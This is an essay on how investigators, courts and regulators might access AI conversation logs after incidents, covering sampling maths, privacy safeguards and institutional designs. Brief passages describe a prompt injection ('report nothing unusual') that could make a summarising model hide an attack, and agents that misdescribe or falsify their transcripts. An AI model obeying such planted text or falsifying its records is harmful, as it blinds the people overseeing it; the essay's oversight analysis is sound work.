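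Supervised questions work only if the company is honest about what it can search, and much of the publishers' July motion is about whether OpenAI was. The publishers say OpenAI told the court that it could not easily search its training data or logs, when it had already built tools to search both and had 78 million de-identified conversations by June 2023. The public version of the motion blacks out much of the testimony behind these claims, so outsiders can't easily judge them.

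An oversight body could check a company's search by adding invented conversations to a copy of the data. If it adds twenty and the search finds twelve, the search is probably missing a large share of similar real cases.

A secure room prevents most copying, but the company usually runs it. When the publishers suing OpenAI inspected its training data, they had to use OpenAI's laptops in a single room in San Francisco. They reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week, and later said that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says that the Times had requested the change that caused the problem, that the change affected only a temporary drive, and that the Times only needed to rerun its searches. Investigators should have a backup of their work that neither side can erase.

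Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some of the most sensitive information to only a few members of an audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Fewer people could then leak it. But the rest of the team would have to rely on what those few noticed, so at least two people should read the same material.

Sometimes investigators need to see names. Suppose the clinic's agent confused two patients called Maria Lopez and cancelled the wrong one's appointment. A redaction tool that replaced every name with "[NAME]" would hide the cause. Someone who isn't working on the case would then need to give the investigators permission to read the original transcripts for particular accounts and dates.

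Goyal and colleagues say that researchers could extend their comparison of access, data and computing power to logs, which would help show when a less intrusive method is good enough. For example, researchers could take an incident with a known cause and give one team statistics, another a de-identified sample and a third the full transcripts. If the second team found the cause as reliably as the third, it would be hard to justify giving investigators users' names in similar cases.

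### Letting software read first

Investigators can use software to summarize conversations so that fewer people have to read them. In 2024, Anthropic described a system called Clio that does this. A model writes down what each conversation is about, leaving out identifying details. The system groups conversations with similar descriptions and discards groups that come from too few users. A model then writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and the output goes through a final check for private details. Anthropic's staff can study the groups without opening the conversations.

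When Anthropic tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the correct topics about 94% of the time. That is accurate enough to learn that many people want help with their taxes, but it would not explain why one clinic's agent failed. Clio also protects users by discarding unusual conversations, which are often the ones an incident investigator wants.

Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI summaries when information is too sensitive for auditors to see directly. A summary of one transcript is more useful to an investigator than a summary of a group, but its errors matter more. The model may omit the sentence that explains the failure, or describe something that never happened. It may also follow instructions in the text it is summarising. If an attacker had hidden the words "report nothing unusual" in an email that the clinic's agent read, the summary might leave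 out the attack. Investigators should compare a random sample of summaries with the original transcripts, and should not rely only on a model from the company under investigation.

Software that flags suspicious conversations can expose many harmless ones when the failure it looks for is rare. Suppose that 100 conversations in a million contain a particular failure, and that a classifier judges 99% of conversations correctly, whether or not they contain it. It will flag 99 of the 100 real cases, along with 1% of the other 999,900, which is about 10,000 harmless conversations. An investigator who reads everything it flags will read about 100 harmless conversations for every real case.

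Classifiers may also miss new kinds of failure. When Goyal and colleagues tested their lie detectors on types of lie absent from the training data, more computing power helped, but deeper access to the model did not always help. A classifier trained on past incidents may have similar trouble with new ones, so people still need to read some conversations that no software has flagged.

### How many conversations are enough?

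If a behaviour occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance that one random conversation does not show it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that none of *n* random conversations shows it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, investigators need (1 − *p*)ⁿ to be 5%, which for small *p* means reading about 3/*p* conversations.

| How often it happens | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Chance of seeing one in 30,000 |
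|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | Almost certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 95% |
| 1 in 833,000 (24 in 20 million) | About 2.5 million | 3.5% |

The last row uses the rate of word-for-word copying that OpenAI's expert found. At that rate, a sample of 30,000 conversations would probably have contained no examples. Finding none would suggest that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000, not that ChatGPT never copied articles. There could still be up to 100,000 cases among a billion conversations.

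Measuring a rate takes a larger sample than finding one example. Even with 24 cases in 20 million conversations, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 36 per 20 million because of chance alone. This range assumes the sample was random. The publishers say deletions and substitutions left too few of the conversations in which ChatGPT looked up articles online. If they are right, a larger sample chosen the same way would not fix the problem.

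Sampling whole accounts can miss malfunctions that are clustered in a few of them. Imagine a million conversations split evenly among 1,000 business accounts. One account's agent has malfunctioned in 100 conversations, and the others have had no malfunctions. If investigators draw 30,000 individual conversations at random, they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one malfunction. But suppose the company gives them the complete logs of 30 random accounts, so that they can follow each agent's work over time. They still get 30,000 conversations, but have only a 3% chance of getting the account with the malfunctions.

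Sampling individual conversations doesn't fully solve this. Investigators would expect to see about three malfunctions, but they might not realise that all three came from the same account, because de-identification may have removed the account numbers. The company could preserve the connection by replacing each account number with a code, but AOL's codes exposed Arnold. It would be safer to give investigators separate conversations first and let them ask whether particular ones came from the same account.

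Some behaviour is also hard to recognise in the log. If readers spot only one case in ten, perhaps because the agent described its actions misleadingly, the sample must be ten times larger. If an agent has falsified its transcript so well that nobody can tell, no sample is large enough, and investigators would need other evidence, such as the clinic's own calendar.

When investigators know which test, account or date to search, a targeted search takes less work and lets them read fewer conversations from uninvolved people. About 700 of the tens of thousands of agents in one test joined the attack on Hugging Face. A few hundred random transcripts from that test would probably have included at least one from an attacking agent, but the same number from all of OpenAI's traffic would almost certainly have included none.

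A search finds only the conversations that match its terms, so a search for "cancelled" would miss an appointment that the agent moved to the wrong year. Investigators could then read a random sample of the conversations that the search did not return. If they find several more cases there, they need better search terms.

### Who else might get the logs?

Logs can spread once someone outside the company has a right to them. Wang ordered OpenAI to give the 20 million conversations to the publishers and also to a second group of plaintiffs in related cases, as OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) explains.

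Police already ask AI companies for users' data. In 2025, federal investigators used a narrow warrant to ask OpenAI who had written two ChatGPT prompts that a suspect had described to an undercover agent. If an oversight body held millions of transcripts and was free to share them, police could get users' conversations from it without a warrant.

The use of logs for immigration enforcement is a particular danger, since people ask chatbots about their immigration status. In 2025 the US tax agency agreed to share information with immigration authorities and gave them the addresses that about 47,000 people had provided in order to pay tax. A federal judge halted the sharing that November.

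Logs can also be stolen, even when a court order forbids lawyers to publish the transcripts. In August 2025 the US federal courts said they were strengthening the protection of their electronic filing system, which holds both sealed and public documents, after a series of cyberattacks.

A law could forbid an oversight body from disclosing users' conversations for anything except the investigation that required them. The best argument for this is that users never agreed to become sources for the police, and may stop asking about an illness or a visa if they think the police could see their conversations. The police would also lose relatively little, because they could still use a warrant to seek the conversations from the company.

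One objection to a strict ban on disclosure is that it could protect a criminal if the company has deleted its copy of a log and the body holds the only one. But that copy survived only because of the investigation, and without it the police would have had nothing. A more serious objection is that an investigator may find a credible plan to kill someone. The law should allow disclosure to prevent an imminent threat to life, and require a record of who made the decision and why. A general exception for "serious crime" would be much easier to interpret too broadly.

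Later legislators could also repeal the ban. US census law required confidentiality, but Congress weakened it during the Second World War, and in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. An oversight body should therefore delete its copies by a fixed date after each case closes, so that nobody can misuse them if the law changes.

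### What should users be told, and what should they get?

Telling people that investigators have read their conversations lets them object, complain about misuse or add something that the log doesn't show. If the sample is de-identified, notifying users individually would require re-identifying them, so a public notice makes more sense. In *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI told users which dates the sample covered and that it excluded business customers. This let people judge whether their chats might be included, but the post also attacked the company's opponent. An oversight body should publish its own, more neutral notice.

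When investigators read an identified transcript, the user should normally get an individual notice. The company could send it so that the body doesn't have to collect contact details. The body should be able to delay the notice for a limited period, because it might warn a suspect. Too many notices might alarm people unnecessarily, but there will be few if the body reads few identified transcripts.

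An injured user should have a stronger right to the part of the log that concerns them. Existing privacy laws may not entitle them to see the hidden instruction or tool result that explains what went wrong. The user has the best reason to look for the cause, and reading their own conversation barely intrudes on anyone else's privacy. They could take the records to a doctor, a lawyer or another expert without waiting for the oversight body to choose their case.

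Companies could reasonably object that a log may contain other people's information or details of a security weakness, but they could redact those parts and have the oversight body check the redactions. Verifying the identity of the person requesting a log is harder. In 2019 James Pavur, then a doctoral student at Oxford, used European privacy law to request his fiancée's data from 150 organisations, with her permission. About a quarter of those that held data on her handed it over without properly checking his identity. An abusive partner could request a victim's chatbot logs in the same way, and those logs may include questions about how to leave the relationship.

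An AI developer can ask a user to log in and confirm the request through a second channel, but the clinic's patients may never have had an account with the developer, which might not know which "Maria Lopez" was writing. The clinic would have to confirm her identity and pass on the request, and the developer could then release only the entries about her appointment.

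## Which institution should decide who gets access?

Before an investigator reads a sample of conversations, or a patient receives her own log entries, somebody has to approve the request. Six kinds of institution could do it:

- the AI company, through its contracts with evaluators
- a regulator with examiners stationed inside the company, as in banking
- an independent accident investigator, like the one for American air crashes
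- a monitor whom a court appoints
- a licensed private auditor
- a public body that vets outside researchers, which Europe has had since October 2025.

### Bank examiners read almost everything and publish little

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, stations teams of examiners at the largest ones. The law lets them examine all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. The bank keeps its own records, and the examiners read them on site. Managers can dispute a finding, but the examiners write the report.

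A bank can show its regulator a privileged legal memo without losing the right to withhold it from others. An AI law could copy this rule, which would weaken one reason for companies to use legal privilege to keep incident analysis secret.

Bank examination reports and ratings are confidential, and even the bank is not allowed to publish them. The public sees formal enforcement orders and, after an expensive failure, a review of what went wrong. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's review disclosed that supervisors had 31 open findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. Examiners had found many of the problems but hadn't made the bank fix them in time, and depositors couldn't see the findings.

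Bank regulators keep banks' ratings secret partly because a bad rating could start a run. AI companies have no depositors who could suddenly withdraw their money, so this justification mostly doesn't apply to them.

Examiners can read customers' accounts without notifying the customers. But under a 1978 privacy law, an agency that passes those records to another agency generally has to certify that they are relevant to a legitimate law enforcement inquiry and notify the customer. Later legislation widened the law's exceptions.

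Banking also shows the risk of letting companies choose their regulator. In March 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved from the Comptroller to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which also relied on fees from the firms it supervised. Countrywide nearly failed within a year, and Congress later abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision.

### The accident investigator brings the company in

The National Transportation Safety Board has five members and about 400 staff. After an air crash, the operator must preserve the wreckage, recorders and paperwork until the board takes custody or releases them. The board can enter premises and issue subpoenas.

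The US National Transportation Safety Board invites the manufacturer, the airline and often a union to join the fact-finding as "parties", because their engineers know the aircraft. Lawyers, insurers and people who represent claimants can't take part. Parties may propose conclusions, but the board's own staff do the analysis, and its members vote on the probable cause.

Letting companies take part in its investigations gives the National Transportation Safety Board, a small agency, a lot of outside expertise. It also gives the companies an early look at evidence that may later be used against them. A RAND study that the board commissioned in the late 1990s warned about this conflict of interest. The board's main safeguard is a rule against parties publishing evidence without its permission. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from an investigation of a fatal crash after the company released information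 that blamed the driver, though Tesla said it had already decided to leave. In 2024 the board cut off Boeing's access to evidence because Boeing had briefed journalists about an investigation.

Two other cases are closer to the problems with AI logs. After a Tesla driver died in Florida in 2016, investigators needed Tesla's help to interpret the car's data because only the company had the software. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder, which kept only two hours of sound, recorded over the event before anyone secured it. Someone investigating an AI incident could likewise have full legal authority and still be unable to establish what happened, because the logs are in an undocumented format or were deleted on schedule.

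The NTSB's rule on cockpit recordings would suit AI transcripts well. The board cannot publish the audio, but it publishes a written transcript of the parts it considers relevant when it holds a hearing or opens its public file of factual reports. Families and reporters can check the board's reasoning without hearing a pilot's last words. Courts cannot admit the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so claimants have to prove their case from the underlying facts.

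### Court monitors arrive after somebody has lost

A court monitor checks whether an organisation is obeying a judge's order or a settlement. American police forces have had many. The settlement usually gives the monitor access to files, staff and premises, while the police keep the originals. If the police refuse a request, the monitor can go straight to a judge who already knows the case and can hold the city in contempt. The Los Angeles commission spent years trying to get this kind of enforcement. Both sides normally see a draft of the monitor's report and comment on it. The final version goes on the public court record without its confidential parts.

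Judges also appoint monitors for companies. In 2013 a judge appointed Michael Bromwich to monitor Apple after finding that it had conspired to raise e-book prices. Apple objected to his fees and his requests to interview its executives. An appeals court let him continue, on the understanding that he would assess Apple's compliance programme and not look for new violations.

A monitor would suit an AI company that had already concealed an incident or ignored a subpoena. It would be of little use in the first week after an accident, because somebody must first sue and either win or settle. Whether a monitor's reports are published also depends on who installed the monitor. HSBC's monitor reported under the bank's agreement with prosecutors, and in 2017 an appeals court kept that report secret.

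### Licensed auditors need somebody to audit them

Private auditors could probably recruit AI specialists faster than a government agency. Brundage and colleagues propose a licensing body that would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect the accountants who audit listed companies. They also want standard contract terms, so that a developer can't shop for a lenient auditor.

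Past failures by auditors whom companies choose and pay justify that caution. In 2017 PricewaterhouseCoopers reported to the Federal Trade Commission that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. Its assessment covered the period in which Facebook learned that a researcher had passed millions of users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. Inspecting the auditors helps, but they may try to cheat the inspections. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 after former employees of the audit oversight board helped it get stolen lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, which KPMG staff then used.

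Brundage and colleagues also describe four levels of confidence that an audit could provide. They put the best current practice at the first level and consider the third and fourth not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level. For now, a licence would certify that an auditor was competent and independent, but not that the auditor could rule out such deception.

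### Europe's vetted researchers are still waiting

Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law regulating online platforms, lets researchers use non-public data from services with more than 45 million users in the EU to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections. A public authority in the country where the company is based decides who gets the data, not the company itself. For most of these services, that authority is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

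The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. A researcher applies through an online portal and must show a link to a research organisation, independence from commercial interests, a need for the data and a plan to protect it. The regulator has 80 working days to refuse with reasons or send the company a formal request, though it can take longer if it explains why.

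The regulator also sets the terms of access. It can require a secure computing environment where each researcher has an individual login, the operator logs every access, and researchers have enough computing power for their work. The company must supply codebooks and change logs so researchers can understand the data.

The company can object only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. Commercial concerns can change how it provides the data but do not automatically justify a refusal. If the regulator rejects the objection, the company can propose mediation at its own expense. If mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands. Either side can go to court at any time.

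As written, this procedure is better than any other for outside researchers, but it had given none of them access by the autumn of 2026. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May, some of them about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that no researcher had obtained access by then. In September, almost eleven months after the portal opened, regulators still had not approved any application, according to notes on a conference talk by Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine*.

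One refusal is public because the applicants wrote about it. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their team applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened, to study paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Two of the three team members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. In February 2026 the Irish regulator refused the application, finding that it failed five of seven requirements. The team had not proved their status as researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. They had filed through the Dutch regulator and expected Dutch law to apply, but the Dutch regulator's assessment was only an opinion, and the procedure was entirely Irish.

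Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They had applied before the regulators published guidance, and they now think universities should treat an application as a legal case, with lawyers and security staff helping to prepare it. That is fair advice, but it favours large universities. The burden also falls on one authority in a small country.

The full procedure can take nearly eight months even if everyone meets the deadlines: up to 16 weeks for the initial decision, 30 days for an objection and the ruling on it, and up to 13 weeks for mediation. An AI company may delete a business customer's logs after 30 days, and Article 40 doesn't appear to let the regulator require companies to preserve data in the meantime.

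The regulator must publish a summary of every request it sends to a company, but the rules don't require it to do the same for refusals. If Goanta and Iamnitchi had kept quiet, outsiders would have known much less about what the regulator rejects and why.

Letting companies decide also has problems. The Act has a separate route for public data, in which researchers apply to the platform itself. On what seems to be this route, X rejected about three quarters of applications and TikTok approved about three quarters, according to Bruns's notes on Snurblog. Both companies were applying the same law, though the applications they received may have differed in quality. The European Commission has since fined X, partly for obstructing researchers. Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* explains that the decision treated high access charges as an unlawful restriction.

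The procedure will soon apply directly to AI logs. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first chatbot to fall under these rules (Schumacher, 2026, *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply (Pinsent Masons, *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). The Act has no category for AI services, so ChatGPT counts as a search engine, and OpenAI may well argue that conversations without a web search are out of scope. Even if OpenAI loses that argument, the procedure would be a poor way to investigate a single accident because it is meant for research into broad risks.

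### The same five questions for each

| Candidate | Can it compel records? | Who can dismiss it? | Has it the skill? | Does it protect users? | Must it explain itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company, by contract | It already has them | Nobody outside; it can end an evaluator's access | Yes | As far as it chooses, within privacy law | No |
| Regulator with resident examiners | Yes, as part of routine examination | The government | It must recruit it | Limits on sharing, with exceptions | To the company; seldom to the public |
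| Accident investigator | Yes, by subpoena | The president, in practice | Some; it borrows the rest | Strict limits on releasing recordings | Yes, in a public report |
| Court monitor | Through the judge | The judge | It hires specialists | By court order | Yes, usually in public |
| Licensed auditor | Only if a law says so | The company or the licensing body | Probably the most, outside the companies | By contract and licence | Often only in a summary |
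| Researcher-vetting body | Yes, for approved projects | The government, within legal limits | Not much yet | Yes, case by case | To applicants; it must publish only approvals |

The accident investigator, the only candidate whose normal job is to find causes, does best on explanation. Its weak point is its members' protection from dismissal. By law, a president may remove an NTSB member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, yet in May 2025 President Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, the vice chair, before his term had ended. The resident examiner has the widest access but the weakest duty to inform the public. None of the six candidates does well on all five questions, which is a reason to divide the work among several bodies.

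### Should a government hold the conversations?

A regulator could avoid depending on companies by keeping its own copy of the logs. But a later government could search them for unrelated purposes, as has happened with tax and census records.

Until 2015 the National Security Agency collected American phone records in bulk, showing who called whom, and searched them itself. Congress then left the records with the phone companies and made the agency get a court's approval for each target. This separated the roles of custodian, gatekeeper and investigator: the phone companies kept the records, the court decided who could see them, and the agency investigated.

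The change stopped the agency from holding everyone's records, but it did a poor job of limiting how many records the agency received. In 2017 the court's orders covered 40 targets, and the agency received more than 534 million records, including duplicates, because each order extended to the contacts of a target's contacts. In 2018 the agency began deleting three years of records after discovering that companies had sent it some records it had no right to receive. So whoever controls access to AI logs should approve a maximum number of conversations as well as a reason for reading them.

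### Custodian, gatekeeper and investigator

An organization that both investigates incidents and controls access to the records has a reason to approve its own requests. If it also holds a complete copy of the records, it is a target for thieves. In 2026 the evaluator METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but few evaluators could defend a large archive of private conversations against a determined government.

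A workable arrangement might have these parts:

- **Custodian:** the company keeps its originals, and after a serious incident an independent archive keeps an encrypted copy that it can't read.
- **Gatekeeper:** a small access panel, with a judge in the chair, a privacy specialist and an engineer, holds the decryption keys and rules on requests.
- **Investigator:** an accident board modelled on the NTSB finds the cause and publishes it. Victims, researchers and auditors apply to the same panel.

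Involving more bodies can cause delay, since each one adds paperwork and can blame another for being slow. The Dutch regulator's opinion in the TikTok case took time and had no legal force. Every body in the chain should therefore have the power to decide something and a deadline for deciding it. If the panel misses its deadline, undisputed requests should go ahead automatically.

### An illustration: two deaths and three requests

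In a hypothetical case, a pharmacy chain uses an AI agent to handle repeat prescriptions. The agent confuses two strengths of a blood thinner, and eleven patients take five times their dose, two of whom die. The agent's developer holds the prompts and the safety filter's results, the chain holds the tool calls, and a cloud provider has backups.

| Day | Who acts | What they do | Deadline | Appeal |
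|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pharmacy chain | Reports the deaths to the accident board | 24 hours after learning of them | It can dispute later whether the law required a report |
| 1 | Accident board | Orders all three record holders to stop deletion | Takes effect on receipt | To the panel within 5 days; the records stay frozen |
| 4 | Developer and chain | Send encrypted copies to the archive | 3 days after the order | To the panel, before the deadline |
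| 6 | Board, a victim's daughter and a university team | Ask the panel for access | Before the freeze ends on day 90 | A refused applicant can go to court within 7 days |
| 11 | Developer | Objects to part of the university's request | 5 days after the requests | The panel rules on the objection |
| 12 | Panel | Approves everything undisputed | 1 day after objections close | To a court within 7 days |
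| 21 | Panel | Rules on the disputed part | 10 days after the objection | To a court within 7 days; only this part waits |
| 31 | Panel | Publishes its decision and reasons | 10 days after the ruling | Anyone affected can ask a court to withhold a passage |
| 180 | Accident board | Publishes the cause and its recommendations | 6 months after the report | Parties can correct facts in the draft, but not veto findings |
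| 270 | Archive | Destroys its copies | 90 days after the board's report | A court can extend this for a pending lawsuit |

The board asks for the identified transcripts of the eleven orders, the agent's reasoning, the tool results and the exact model version. The daughter, her father's executor, asks only for the entries about his prescription. The chain checks her identity because the developer doesn't know her. Nobody objects to either request, so both can start reading on day 12.

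The university team wants to know how often such agents confuse doses. It asks for 30,000 de-identified prescription conversations and the rules of the safety filter that should have caught the error. The developer accepts the request for the sample but objects to handing over the rules, because they would help people evade the filter and rivals copy it. As under Article 40, it must propose an alternative, so it offers a list of the conversations the filter flagged.

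The panel accepts most of this. The researchers can count the filter's misses without knowing its rules, so they get the sample and the flags. The board needs to know why the filter failed, so its investigators may read the rules on the developer's premises. The two applicants therefore get different access to the same document, which a single label of "confidential" or "public" would not allow.

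The published decision names the company but not the patients, the daughter or the engineers. It lists the three requests, the number of conversations in each, the reason for withholding the rules and the ten days the panel took to decide.

### The same case under a hostile government

Now suppose the government has recently banned a drug the chain used to sell and wants to find the people who ordered it. It replaces the director of the accident board. On day 1, the new director freezes all the chain's prescription conversations, instead of only those from the eleven orders and the surrounding week.

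This exposes a fault in the timetable, which keeps records frozen during an appeal. The freeze stops a dishonest company from destroying evidence, but it also lets a government acting in bad faith accumulate conversations that would otherwise have been deleted. A freeze that extends beyond the accounts and dates connected to the reported harm should lapse after 72 hours unless the panel confirms it. In this case, the panel refuses to confirm the broader freeze on day 3, and the chain returns to its normal deletion schedule. By day 4, the archive receives only the records connected to the reported harm, which it can't decrypt.

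On day 6 the director asks for the names of everyone who ordered the banned drug. The panel refuses because the names can't help explain the overdose, and it publishes the refusal on day 31. The director can appeal within seven days, but would have to explain in open court what the names were for.

The government's easiest next step is to bypass the panel and have police or security agencies demand the records directly from the developer and the chain, which still have the originals. Perez describes how quickly a government can act. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models. The directive has never been published, and its legal basis is unstated. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. That order concerned access to models, not logs, and Anthropic could criticise it publicly, but an order for logs might come with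 a ban on mentioning it.

Splitting the roles can't protect records from a government that controls the courts or can legally compel the company, but it does keep the accident system from creating a second collection to seize. To protect the existing copies, Congress, the courts and a medical body could each appoint one member of a panel, with any two members needed to decrypt a file. The archive could also have standing instructions to destroy its copies if legislators abolished the panel. An investigator might lose some evidence, but otherwise the police could get a list of patients.

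A government might instead want to suppress the case, perhaps because its own clinics used the agent. The director would then not open an investigation or order a freeze, so the daughter and the researchers should be able to ask the panel for a freeze themselves and get an answer within one day. They could still learn a lot without the board.

### The same case with a developer abroad

In the last version, the government is honest, but the developer is in another country and has no local office. The chain reports the deaths on day 1 and freezes its own tool calls. The developer ignores the order and files no objection on day 11. On day 12 the panel approves access to the prompts and filter results, but nobody can obtain them.

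The panel could ask a court to seek help from the developer's home country, but that process is slow and used mainly for criminal cases. A US presidential review group estimated in 2013 that foreign requests for evidence held in the United States took about ten months on average. Some countries also forbid companies to answer foreign requests. China's Data Security Law, for example, bars them from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval.

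Acting before the accident, through the customer, is much easier. A law could require a business that uses an AI agent for something as dangerous as prescriptions to keep its own copy of every prompt, output and tool result for a year. The chain would then hold most of what the board needed, and might hold all of it if it ran a freely downloadable model on its own servers. Otherwise, it might not have the agent's full reasoning, because some developers show customers only a summary.

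The EU already requires many foreign AI providers to appoint a representative in the EU, which gives a regulator someone on whom to serve legal papers. In this case, the panel could give such a representative ten days to produce the missing records. If nothing arrived, the regulator could suspend sales of the agent to pharmacies, and the developer could appeal but would have to appear in a local court. A country with a small market might not have enough leverage for this to work. The board would then have to publish on day 180 that it could not determine why the filter failed and that the developer had refused to help.

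Aviation solved a similar problem by treaty. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated the aircraft each have the right to send a representative. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in 2019, Ethiopia led the inquiry, the NTSB took part because Boeing is American, and French specialists downloaded the data from the flight recorders. A similar treaty for AI would let the country where the patients died run the investigation, while an official from the developer's country used that country's law to get the logs.
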